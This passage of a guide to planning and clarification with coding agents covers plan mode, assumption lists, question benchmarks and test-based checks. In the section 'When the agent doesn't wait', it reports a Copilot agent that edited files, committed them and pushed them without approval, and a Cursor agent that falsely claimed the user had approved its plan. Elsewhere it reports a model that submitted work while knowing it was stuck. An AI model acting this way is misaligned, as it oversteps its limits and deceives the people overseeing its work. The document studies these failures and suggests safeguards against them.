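*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) describes how Claude Code rebuilt ten Linux utilities from their manuals. Before writing any code, the agent recorded every place where the manual lacked information or was ambiguous, and suggested a resolution. A person then decided how to resolve each one, and the decision became part of the plan. When the researchers tested the finished programs with random input, they were typically as reliable as the human-written versions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the planning step, but the procedure is easy to copy.

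If a plan with all six parts is too long to read, the steps are the first thing to shorten. The constraints should stay, because a missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing step.

### A weak plan and a strong plan for OpenRefine

The developers' patch for OpenRefine follows the unstated rule that CSV import must not change. It adds two lines inside the TSV branch to stop the parsing library, Univocity, from removing whitespace at the start and end of values. Suppose an agent misreads the request as covering every separator-based format. The two plans below are invented, and both contain this misreading.

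The invented weak plan:

> 1. Update the importer to respect `trimStrings`.
> 2. Preserve leading and trailing whitespace when trimming is off.
> 3. Add tests for the new behaviour and run the full test suite.

A developer with TSV files in mind would probably approve this, since every line would also be true of the correct fix. The misreading is in the words "the importer", which the developer takes to mean the code for TSV files and the agent uses to mean the whole class. The third step offers little protection, because the agent will write tests that match its own reading. The existing tests will catch the mistake only if one of them covers whitespace in CSV files.

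The invented strong plan:

> With `trimStrings` off, imported values should keep the spaces at both ends. I plan to turn off the parser's whitespace removal in `SeparatorBasedImporter.parseOneFile` for all separator-based formats. This will change TSV and CSV imports with trimming off. It must not change imports with trimming on, or how lines split into columns. To test it, I'll import a TSV value and a CSV value with a space at each end and check that both keep their spaces. You didn't say whether CSV should change, so I've assumed that it should, for consistency.

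This plan is as wrong as the first, but a developer who knows the rule about CSV can see the mistake and correct it in a sentence. A developer who doesn't know the rule can at least take a specific question to someone who does.

An agent that hasn't noticed it is making an assumption will leave out the last line. The "Will change" line would still expose the mistake, because the agent only has to describe the effect of its own edit to write it. So it is probably the most useful line in the plan, and requesting it takes almost no effort.

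After the correction, the edit moves inside the TSV branch, and CSV is added to the list of things that must not change. The second test must check that CSV import gives the same result as before. The edit then matches the reference plan, which has only two steps: find the TSV branch and turn off Univocity's whitespace removal there.

A plan longer than the patch may seem excessive, and someone who can already describe the fix as "turn off whitespace removal in the TSV settings" doesn't need one. People who report bugs often can't be that precise, but for them a restatement that includes what will stay the same might be enough.

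### How plan mode works

Plan mode makes part of this procedure a setting. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) examined Claude Code's December 2025 implementation and found it simpler than he had expected. When the user switched plan mode on, Claude Code added a prompt to the conversation telling the model not to edit anything except its plan file or run any tool that would change the system. It added reminders as the session went on.

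The prompt told the model to work in four phases: read the code and ask questions, design an approach, check the design against the user's request, and write the final plan. The plan was an ordinary text file in its own folder, and the model seemed to write it with the same tool it used to edit code. When the plan was ready, the model called another tool, which read the file and opened a screen where the user could approve the plan.

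The tools for editing code remained available, and Ronacher found nothing except the prompt that stopped the model from using them. He concluded that a user could get similar behaviour, though not the approval screen, by pasting in a similar prompt. He prefers to work on a plan with the agent in a file he can see and edit.

According to the instructions Ronacher quotes, the final plan was supposed to include only the recommended approach, list the paths of the critical files, and be short enough to scan quickly. Constraints came up in the directions for an earlier phase, designing the approach. Unless Anthropic has changed this, users who want the constraints in the plan they approve may need to ask for them.

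Enforcement is stricter now. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code blocks edits to the user's code until the user approves the plan. The exception is a terminal session where the user has made "bypass permissions" available, a mode that skips almost all approval prompts. In such a session, the model is still instructed not to edit, but Claude Code doesn't block its edits. Ronacher normally gives the agent all permissions, so some of what he found may reflect this exception rather than an older design.

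Shell commands follow separate rules. By default, a second model reviews the commands the agent wants to run while planning, and Claude Code runs the ones it approves. If that model isn't available, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a fixed read-only set. Planning in Claude Code is therefore not strictly read-only, since the reviewing model could approve a command that changes something.

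Plan mode still gives more protection than typing "don't change anything yet". Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode, in which the second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Ordinary edits to files in the project folder skip that review, so a typed instruction not to edit them works only if the agent obeys it. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the prompt explicitly calls for them.

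Other companies document firmer limits. In Snowflake's plan mode, the agent can't create, edit or delete project files. It can run only read-only shell commands, such as `ls` and `git log`, and read-only database queries. xAI's *Plan mode*, the documentation for its terminal agent, describes a tool that rejects edits to any file except the agent's plan file until the user approves the plan. The user must review the plan even when automatic approval is on. These are the vendors' descriptions of their own products, and a bug could still let an edit through.

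Firm limits can also make the agent more likely to base its plan on a wrong guess about the cause of a bug. Snowflake rules out installing and building software during planning, so the agent may be unable to reproduce a bug before it proposes a fix. For OpenRefine, that could mean writing the plan without ever having imported a TSV file. One compromise is to let the agent experiment in a disposable copy of the project and keep the real one locked until the plan is approved.

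### When the agent doesn't wait

GitHub (2026) announced plan mode for Copilot CLI in January. According to GitHub's *CLI best practices*, the agent asks clarifying questions, saves a plan to `plan.md` and waits for approval before implementing it. The GitHub user armaansood describes a session in which version 0.0.397 didn't wait for approval (*Agent Ignored PLAN Mode and Implemented Without User Approval*, issue 1176 in the tool's public bug tracker).

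The user had switched on plan mode and asked the agent to investigate some missing files and update a set of agent instructions. The agent looked through the code and tried to write its plan. It then edited three files, committed the changes and pushed them to the shared repository, despite the instruction "Do NOT start implementing unless the user explicitly asks".

The report suggests that an old plan file may have confused the agent. Its attempt to create `plan.md` failed because the file already existed from an earlier task, and the agent may have concluded that it was continuing approved work. This explanation seems to be the agent's own, since it contains the phrase "When I attempted to create plan.md". It is best treated as a guess, because models can give plausible but false reasons for their behaviour. The wording of the request, which asked for an update, might also have contributed.

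Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar problem. In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, a thread on the company's forum, a reply confirms a bug that made plan mode go straight to implementation. The agent also falsely claimed that the user had written "Implement the plan as specified…" A false approval is worse than a missing one because the agent may keep treating it as permission.

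Individual bug reports don't show how often this happens, but they are a reason to run a quick `git status` before reading the plan. The command lists files that have changed since the last commit, so if the developer started from a clean copy, any entry other than the plan file means that the agent has already begun. It wouldn't have revealed the edits in issue 1176, because the agent had committed them, so it's useful to check `git log` as well.

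Blocking a premature push is safer than discovering it afterwards. Claude Code users can write deny rules, which block a chosen tool or command in every permission mode, including the one that skips approval prompts. A rule against `git push` would keep the change on the developer's machine, where it is easy to undo.

In Claude Code, Shift+Tab usually switches modes, but it approves the plan when the plan approval screen is open. A user trying to leave plan mode could therefore start the work by accident. Pressing Esc first avoids this.

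From the same screen, the user can approve the plan and review each edit, let the agent work on its own, or send it back to keep planning. Ctrl+G opens the plan in a text editor. Any correction should go into the plan, even if the agent has already agreed to it in conversation, because some set-ups clear the planning conversation on approval and leave the agent with little else to work from. For OpenRefine, the user should check that "CSV import must not change" is in the file before approving it.

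## Drawing out the model's assumptions and the decisions it leaves open

A user can agree with every line of a plan and still miss a decision they wanted to make. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Nikos, a fictional programmer building a website for a conference's paper submissions. He asks an agent to restrict what each user can see on a paper's page. The agent's plan contains the line "Reviewer identities should be hidden from authors to ensure a blind review process." That sounds right to Nikos, so he approves it. But he wants double-blind review, in which reviewers can't see the authors' names either, and nothing in the plan reminds him of this.

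The line accurately describes what the agent will build. But a plan lists what the agent will do, so it usually leaves out the options the agent rejected or never considered, and a guess looks the same as a fact the agent found in the code. A participant in the researchers' user study recognised the problem only when answering a survey about the finished software: "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

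### Asking for the assumptions

The user can ask for what the plan leaves out.

> Go through your plan item by item. For every choice my request didn't settle, tell me what you chose, one realistic alternative, and what I would notice if you switched. Also tell me how sure you are of each choice and why.

Nikos might then read: "Reviewers will see the authors' names. The alternative is double-blind review, which would hide them. I'm unsure because I found nothing in the project about which you use." If the assumption is wrong, he could correct it in a few seconds.

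The alternative is the most useful part because it shows the reader that there was a choice. Requiring one also keeps the list short. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) counts a choice as an implicit assumption only if some alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently for at least one input. "I assumed the page should load without errors" fails this condition, so it doesn't belong on the list.

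The reason for the model's confidence is more useful than a percentage, because the user can check a reason such as "the existing tests expect this". A bad guess can come with 90% confidence, and the user has no way to check that number.

Having the model consider design decisions one by one probably helps too. In a preliminary test on 30 small programming tasks, Wu compared a plain request for a list of assumptions with a two-step prompt that had the model first reason through every design decision in the code. The plain request scored 0.41 and the two-step prompt 0.59 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of listed assumptions that are correct) with recall (the share of the real assumptions that the model finds).

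### Assumption lists and interviews

The user can also have the model interview them.

> Read the relevant code first. Then ask me about anything you can't settle from the project, one question at a time and five at most. Recommend an answer to each and tell me what depends on it.

A model can only ask about a gap it has noticed, as with the calendar quarters. To list its assumptions, it can compare its plan or code with the request and look for anything the request didn't call for. This may reveal gaps it filled silently. A list written before the work starts will still miss assumptions that arise later, like the one about the missing `sudo` command.

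In Wu's preliminary test, a prompt for clarifying questions scored 0.37, compared with 0.59 for the assumption list. But the comparison favoured the list, because the correct answers were choices in finished code and the model had to ask its questions before any code existed. A sensible question about something the code didn't depend on would have lowered the score.

An interview question can remind the user of something missing from both the request and the plan, an advantage this test couldn't measure. It therefore makes sense to get the list first and then hold a short interview about whatever is still open.

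### Linking assumptions to code with AssumptionMiner

Wu's system, AssumptionMiner, links each assumption to the code that depends on it. In the main example, the system takes five steps to handle the request "Implement a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token."

1. A language model writes the code.
2. The model receives the request and the code together, reasons about each decision the request didn't require, and writes a record for each one. The record holds a description, a category such as security or error handling, the reason for the choice, the alternatives, a confidence score and a severity rating.
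3. A program searches the code for keywords from each record and links the record to the matching lines.
4. The developer sees the records as cards beside the code, and can edit a description or pick an alternative.
5. For each linked region, the model receives the old assumption, the new one and the code with five lines of context on either side. It rewrites only that region.

The login code rests on at least five assumptions. It hashes passwords with MD5, issues session tokens that never expire, raises a bare error after three failed attempts, keeps sessions in memory, and searches users one by one. MD5 is the serious problem because someone who steals the stored passwords can test guesses against them very quickly, whereas bcrypt is slow by design. Ordinary tests won't reveal this, because users can log in with either.

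When the developer changes MD5 to bcrypt, the system rewrites the password function and leaves the session code alone. On a scale where 0 means identical text, the new code differs from the old by 0.40, compared with 0.85 when the model regenerates everything. The alternatives also need checking. Wu's example lists both SHA-256 and bcrypt as preferable to MD5, but SHA-256 is fast, like MD5, and is a poor choice for passwords on its own.

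Wu tested the system on 180 tasks with 676 reference assumptions. The best combination of open models reached an F1 of 0.82, but this score counted an assumption as found if they listed any assumption in the same category. It fell to 0.66 when they also had to identify the same decision. GPT-4o wrote the reference lists, and people checked them for only 30 of the tasks. The programs averaged 11 lines, and 13 of the 676 assumptions concerned storage or security, where wrong guesses can do the most damage. The models sometimes invented assumptions, such as tokens that expire after an hour in code with no expiry. Asking for a line reference with each assumption would make invented ones easier to spot.

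The targeted rewriting is less convincing. Only 83.3% of the programs revised this way compiled, while all of them did when the model edited the code normally or regenerated it. Most failures occurred because changing one region broke another that depended on it. The changes were only slightly smaller than with ordinary editing (0.24 against 0.31), and Wu didn't test whether the revised programs behaved correctly. For now, a developer is probably better off asking for the assumption list, telling the agent which choice to change, and letting it edit and test the code as usual.

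### Organising the work around decisions with Aporia

Kasibatla and colleagues built Aporia, a system that collects a user's decisions before an agent writes a feature. The user enters a goal, and an agent reads the project and proposes yes/no questions, five at a time. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. One user, Nikos, is asked, "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" He clicks yes, and the question reminds him to add that reviewers shouldn't see the authors either.

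Nikos's answer goes into a list called the Decision Bank, where he can edit it, withdraw it or add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about. A second agent writes tests for each decision. When Nikos is satisfied with the list, a third agent writes the feature and Aporia runs the tests. The format is based on pilot sessions, in which people felt overwhelmed by too many questions at once and found it tiring to write out every answer.

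The researchers compared Aporia with Claude Code by having each participant use both. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 14 participants were eight students and six professional engineers, all regular users of coding agents. They had 25 minutes per task to extend a conference website. One task was to control who could see what about a paper, and the other was to suggest suitable reviewers. The researchers varied the order of tools and tasks. Claude Code could also ask questions but rarely did.

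After each task, participants described their software's rules without access to the code or the running site. The researchers split each description into single rules, such as whether an unrelated user can open the PDF, and checked each one against the code.

| Average per participant | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules described | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Share of described rules that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% |
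| Rules in the code that the participant didn't mention | 1.7 | 2.6 |

These mistakes can be serious. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when in fact the code let them open the PDF.

The paper reports that mismatches were 79% less likely with Aporia. That figure comes from a statistical model. The averages in the table show a 61% drop, from about 1.3 wrong rules per person to about 0.5. The statistical model also seems to treat some 300 rules from 14 people as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The difference in unmentioned rules could easily be due to chance.

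Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia. They found the Decision Bank the most useful part, rating it 4.4 out of 5, while 11 of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests. This suggests that the questions and the Decision Bank produced most of the benefit, although the study didn't test them separately. The study also measured how well people understood their software, not whether they designed it well. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and also added a rule about authors' mentors and funders, although the site held no data about either.

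### How well agents notice gaps and ask about them

An agent under-asks when it guesses at something it needed the user to settle. It over-asks when the answer to its question is already in the project, makes no difference to the result, or is something the user can't know. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how well agents ask questions, with a language model playing the person who answers. They treat over-asking very differently.

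In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them changes to real code and half SQL database queries. Some gaps were missing values, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be. Others were ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. The agent could ask for help at any time, but it got an answer only if its question targeted one of the planted gaps.

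The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of gaps the agent resolves by asking, with precision, the share of its questions that are relevant. Under-asking lowers recall and over-asking lowers precision. In the researchers' example, an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. An agent that asks only one question and resolves one gap with it would score 33%. Both agents would fail the task, because passing requires resolving every gap.

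In the results below, "solved" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | SQL: recall | SQL: precision | SQL: solved | Code: recall | Code: precision | Code: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 39.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 17.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.3% |
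| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 5.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 2.0% |

When given all the missing information at the start, the same models solved 86% to 91% of the SQL tasks and 67% to 85% of the coding tasks. The drop looks large partly because an agent that misses even one gap fails the task. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four independent gaps, it finds all four in only 14% of attempts. The researchers also kept only tasks that models could rarely pass by guessing, so everyday requests should be easier to get right. All four models now have successors, which may ask better questions.

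When Claude had only the text of the SQL tasks, without access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only once it had seen the data, which is why the interview prompt has the model read first. Trinh and colleagues also found cases where Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A user who asked for open questions before accepting the work might have found this out.

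SWE-Clar, the benchmark of freelance jobs by Li and colleagues, tests whether the model understood the answers it got. After the interview with the simulated client, one copy of the agent builds the software while another answers written questions about what the client wants, with 512 questions across the 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models on both parts, scoring 87.5% on the questions and producing software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks. The model may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to identify the requirements and help write the questions.

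Interviews recovered only part of the missing information. When given the full requirements from the start, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 75% of the tasks instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash completed 71% instead of 39%.

A wrong explanation was a warning that the code might fail. When a model explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when it explained the requirement wrongly. Even after the client had fully disclosed a requirement that was hidden at first, models explained it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time. It is therefore worth asking the agent to restate the answers after an interview, before it starts building.

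SWE-Clar penalises agents indirectly for asking too few questions, through wrong explanations and failed tests, but they can ask as many as they like without losing points. A high score is therefore no evidence that a real client would have tolerated the number of questions.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking. They removed information from 700 versions of real bug reports, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages and similar details appeared to do the most harm, followed by missing guidance on how to write the fix, though the estimates were too uncertain to rank reliably. The researchers also say that the details people omit most often are not the ones that matter most, but their figures are inconsistent. Their text lists expected behaviour as the most common omission, at 65%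 of reports, while their table gives that figure to error information. If the table is correct, the most common omission also appears to be the most harmful.

They also compared questions that were answerable from the full bug report with questions that weren't. The answerable ones were usually about something specific that the user could see or copy, such as "Which Python version?" By contrast, "What is the optimal version?" is a question the agent should work out for itself.

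The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask better questions, and tested it on 250 bug reports. The coding agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs with CLARITI's questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's and 22.4% with none. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three bugs, but it asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. To discourage over-asking, the training lowered CLARITI's reward when a larger share of its questions were redundant, generic or unanswerable. The reward did not account for gaps CLARITI failed to ask about, so under-asking shows up only in the number of bugs fixed. Even after this training, the full report contained answers to only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, though a real user might know more or less than they wrote in the report.

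### Whether questions shift work onto the user

An agent that asks a lot of questions may be asking the user for information it could find itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat and judged that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added in later messages, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project, so asking about those would have wasted users' time.

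The user may also give a wrong answer. In an example by Liu and colleagues, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost. If the agent asks whether it should charge the card again after a timeout, a user who hasn't seen the logs will probably say yes, and customers will pay twice. The agent needs to read the logs before asking and tell the user what it found.

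Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, in which the user doesn't know everything the work requires but the project contains the evidence. Eight leading models had first-submission success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with complete instructions. Having the agent plan first, with no person reading the plan, didn't help the three models tested this way. One had the same success rate as before and two did worse, often because the agent stopped exploring too early and wrote an incomplete plan. A list of assumptions could have the same gaps if the agent hasn't looked at the evidence.

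However, only the user can answer some questions, and if the agent guesses instead of asking, the user has to deal with any wrong guess later. Answering questions also needn't feel like much work. Aporia's users made three times as many decisions as Claude Code's without reporting a significantly higher workload, although a study of 14 people could miss a moderate difference. Several said it was easier to answer yes or no than to think of the decisions themselves. The objection therefore applies most to questions the agent could have answered by reading the project. The user can discourage those by asking the agent to say where it looked before each question.

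### Which assumptions need an answer

The agent should first settle what it can by looking in the project. It should then ask the user about any remaining assumption if the user might well want the alternative and a wrong choice would have serious consequences or be hard to undo. It can state the other assumptions and carry on, and the user can object to any of them.

When a mistake would be hard to undo, the agent should ask even if it is confident. Trinh and colleagues found that the GPT models in their benchmark mostly failed by acting confidently on wrong beliefs. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question if the choice is easy to change later.

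Suppose the requested login system is for an existing shop that has thousands of customers and old code that stores passwords as MD5 hashes. The model's list of assumptions might look like this invented example.

| Assumption | Alternative | What would change | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New passwords use bcrypt | Keep MD5 | Stolen passwords would be easier to guess | State it |
| All customers must reset their passwords | Convert each password at the next login | Customers could carry on without a reset | Ask |
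| Three failed attempts lock the account | Add a short delay | Fewer customers would need help getting back in | Ask |
| Sessions stay in memory | Store them in the database | A restart would no longer log everyone out | Look it up |
| A failed login raises an error | Return a failure code | Other code would have to handle it differently | Look it up |
| Sessions last 24 hours | Choose another length | Customers would log in more or less often | State it |

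The password format matters a great deal, but the model needn't ask about it, because hardly anyone would choose MD5 after seeing the alternative. The session length is a matter of taste, but it is a single number that the user can change at any time. A forced reset, however, can't be undone once thousands of customers have received the email. Locking accounts is easy to reverse in the code, but by then the shop may already have lost sales and spent time on support, and only the owner can say whether the extra security is worth that.

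That leaves the user with two questions to answer and four lines to skim. The agent may need to ask another question if it finds conflicting patterns in the project, for example if half of the existing code raises errors and the other half returns failure codes. It should then show the user both patterns and recommend one.

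## Having the model show its understanding through tests, examples and drafts

A single test can show which of two readings the user meant, but only if the readings give different results on it. Suppose a developer asks for a function that finds the shared elements of two lists. One version might return each shared number once, and another might keep repeats. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], the first version returns [2] and the second returns [2, 2].

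Given the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], both versions return [2, 3], so a developer who sees only that result would approve either one. Finding an input for which the two readings give different results is the hard part of checking by example, because people usually think of ordinary inputs first.

A sample of the work can also show whether the model can do what it describes. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) includes a case in which a model had to make a method raise an error when a web request failed. The model put the check in the right place and chose the right kind of error, but the code didn't compile because it read the error message with functions that didn't exist in the project. A developer who read only a description of the change would probably have approved it.

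### Explaining a concept and failing to use it

Models can also explain an idea correctly and then fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with words that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't.

The researchers define this failure by comparison with people. An interpretation of a concept is a function that classifies every possible definition or example as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation would get all right. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches the correct one on every question in the keystone but differs from it elsewhere.

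Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it that way and write poems with the same mistake, so their definition reveals the problem. A user who trusts a model's restatement of a task assumes that any misunderstanding in the model's work would also appear in the restatement.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to write a new example, and equally often when asked to edit one. They also misjudged whether a given example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this last figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

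In another test, a model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before answering, did so in about 2%. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model's answers can be consistent but wrong.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that the researchers didn't test any people. Students do memorise definitions they can't apply, so the claim that no human would fail in this way is an assumption. The post also questions the paper's doubling of error rates and its use of Reddit posts as examples of psychological biases. To correct for the doubling, the post halves all the error rates, but the paper doubled only those for judging examples, so the post's figure of 20% for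 writing and editing is too low.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) does include people, although it compares solving problems with judging solutions. Among 195 participants, the largest gap between the two was 6.3 percentage points, far smaller than in the reasoning models. This somewhat supports the idea that people's abilities are more consistent with one another than models' abilities are.

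Newer studies find that the gap between explaining and applying varies a lot with the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models that recognise what a person knows or believes can use that knowledge to predict and judge the person's behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. On another benchmark, no model had a gap above 8.5 points.

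In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three models had to work out the law of an invented world and then calculate with it. They failed all 15 trials. A typical mistake was to name the invented law correctly and then calculate with a formula from ordinary physics. In eight trials the model hadn't fully worked out the law, so the study provides little evidence of how often models get the law right but still fail at the calculation.

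The SWE-Clar results are more relevant to code. A correct explanation usually came with code that passed the tests in those results, so an explanation from a recent coding model is some evidence that its code will work, but not a guarantee.

One correct example doesn't prove that a model understands a task. When Mancoridis and colleagues required several correct judgements as well as a correct definition, the models did only modestly better on ten further questions. A developer learns more from an example chosen to rule out a particular misreading than from one that merely looks right.

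### How TiCoder chooses its question

TiCoder, the research system that asks users to accept or reject tests, looks for such examples automatically. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

1. The user describes a function and gives its name and inputs.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. In the simplest case, a test is an input with an expected output.
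3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly, and asks whether the function should behave that way.
5. The user answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the function isn't meant to handle that input.
6. TiCoder discards the candidates that disagree with the answer. It can then ask about another test.
7. At the end, the user gets the remaining programs and the approved tests.

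To compare tests, TiCoder divides the smaller group of candidates by the larger one:

score = min(number that pass, number that fail) / max(number that pass, number that fail)

A score of 1 means an even split, so either answer removes half of the candidates. A score of 0 means all the candidates behave the same way, so the answer doesn't help distinguish between them.

Lahiri illustrates the method with the task of finding the elements that two lists share. Suppose the model has written ten candidates, and six return each shared number once while four keep duplicates.

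| Test | The six set-like candidates | The four that keep duplicates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common([1,2,3], [2,3,4]) == [2,3]` | Pass | Pass | 0/10 = 0 |
| `common([1,2,2], [2,2,3]) == [2,2]` | Fail | Pass | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |

TiCoder asks about the second test. It discards the four candidates that return 2, 2 if the user says no, and the other six if the user says yes. Either way, all the remaining candidates handle repeats the way the user wants. Without the question, a user who wanted a set and picked a candidate at random would have a 40% chance of getting the wrong behaviour.

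A "no" shows only that 2, 2 is wrong. An eleventh candidate that compared every element of one list with every element of the other and returned 2, 2, 2, 2 would remain after the "no", even though it is wrong. In a second version of TiCoder, the user types the correct output, here a single 2, which would also remove this candidate.

The scoring rule sometimes picks a useless question. For one function, the top-scoring test used an empty list. Of the 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, and TiCoder leaves crashes out of the score. The function wasn't meant for empty lists, so the right answer was "undefined", and TiCoder couldn't discard any candidates.

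The user's answers matter because the model's tests can contain the same mistakes as its code. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of a function that should accept two lowercase words joined by an underscore. Two of the model's three tests are wrong, and one faulty candidate passes all three while the correct candidate passes only one. Since TiCoder ranks candidates by the number of tests they pass, the faulty one comes first until the user rejects the wrong tests.

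### The TiCoder user study

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the procedure with 15 Python programmers. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but the study's table lists nine as academics. Each person did three short tasks, one with each of TiCoder's two versions and one without it. In every task, they had to find the correct program among five suggestions or decide that there wasn't one. Four of the suggestions were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5. With TiCoder, people first answered questions about two tests, and if they answered correctly, they had only three or four programs left to check.

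| | Without TiCoder | Accept or reject a test | Type the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Time | 5 min 28 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 14 s |

People who accepted or rejected tests judged the programs correctly about twice as often as without TiCoder. Both versions of TiCoder also significantly reduced people's reported mental load. The improvement to 64% and the time savings could be due to chance.

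The researchers chose tasks for which the model could write useful tests, and made sure the tests removed at least one faulty program, so the conditions favoured TiCoder. The programs were short exercises, so the study doesn't show that developers could judge tests for a large application as easily.

Users can also make mistakes when they have to type the expected output themselves. One task asked for the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with this answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer typed 3. After this mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program, because it treats the user's answer as correct. Showing the answer prevented the mistake here, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it.

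The researchers also ran TiCoder on two collections of programming exercises, using the correct solution to answer its questions in place of a user. On one of them, GPT-4's success rate rose from 67% to 82% after one yes/no question, but only to 84% after five. These results are an upper limit because the simulated user never made a mistake. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of about 46 percentage points within five questions, but the figures in its results table average about 33, even for the version in which the user supplies outputs.

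Putting tests in the prompt helped too, but didn't guarantee that the code would pass them. When the prompt for the same exercises contained all the tests used for grading, GPT-4's code still failed on about one task in five. Newer models will do better on such exercises, but having the agent run the examples as well as read them takes little effort.

### From tests to formal specifications

In an article published in March 2026, Lahiri argues that AI tools should turn what the user wants into specifications that a computer can check, which he calls intent formalization. Tests are the simplest kind, and each one checks the code on a single input. The next kind is a condition that the program checks every time it runs, such as "the result contains no repeats". Two other kinds go further. Logical specifications let a tool prove that the code is right for every input, and specifications written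 in specialised languages are complete enough to generate the code.

A general condition covers far more inputs than a test, but it can have gaps that are hard to see. GPT-4's specification for the shared-elements function required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the result to include all the shared elements.

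Lahiri describes a way to find such gaps with examples. A specification is sound if it accepts correct outputs, and complete if it rejects wrong ones. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, GPT-4's specification correctly accepts 2, 3, but it also accepts an empty list, so it's incomplete. Developers can do the same without formal tools by changing a correct answer into a wrong one and seeing whether the agent's proposed rule or test rejects it.

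The evidence so far comes mostly from small, self-contained functions, and much of it from Lahiri's own group at Microsoft Research. In one result from larger projects, conditions written by models caught one in eight real bugs collected from Java programs. They could be useful as an extra check, but they miss most bugs.

Lahiri also lists seven open problems. The most basic is that only the user knows whether a specification matches what they meant. A proof can show that code follows a specification, but if the specification is based on a misreading of the task, the code will be too. The user still has to check the specification, and a formula with several conditions may be harder to read than the plan it replaces.

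Another problem is that developers mostly change existing programs, so a specification has to cover what should stay the same as well as what should change. Producing and running many candidates also takes a lot of computation when each one changes several files. For the OpenRefine fix, it would take less work to import the same CSV files with the old and new versions and compare the results. The model can then ask the developer about any differences, and nobody has to write a specification.

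### Turning draft code back into plain language

People who don't read code can check a draft if the system translates it for them. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) describe an Excel add-in they built to do this, using a technique they call grounded abstraction matching. The user types a request, OpenAI's original Codex model writes code, and the add-in runs it and shows the result. A separate program then translates the code, which the user never sees, into short, editable steps in plain language.

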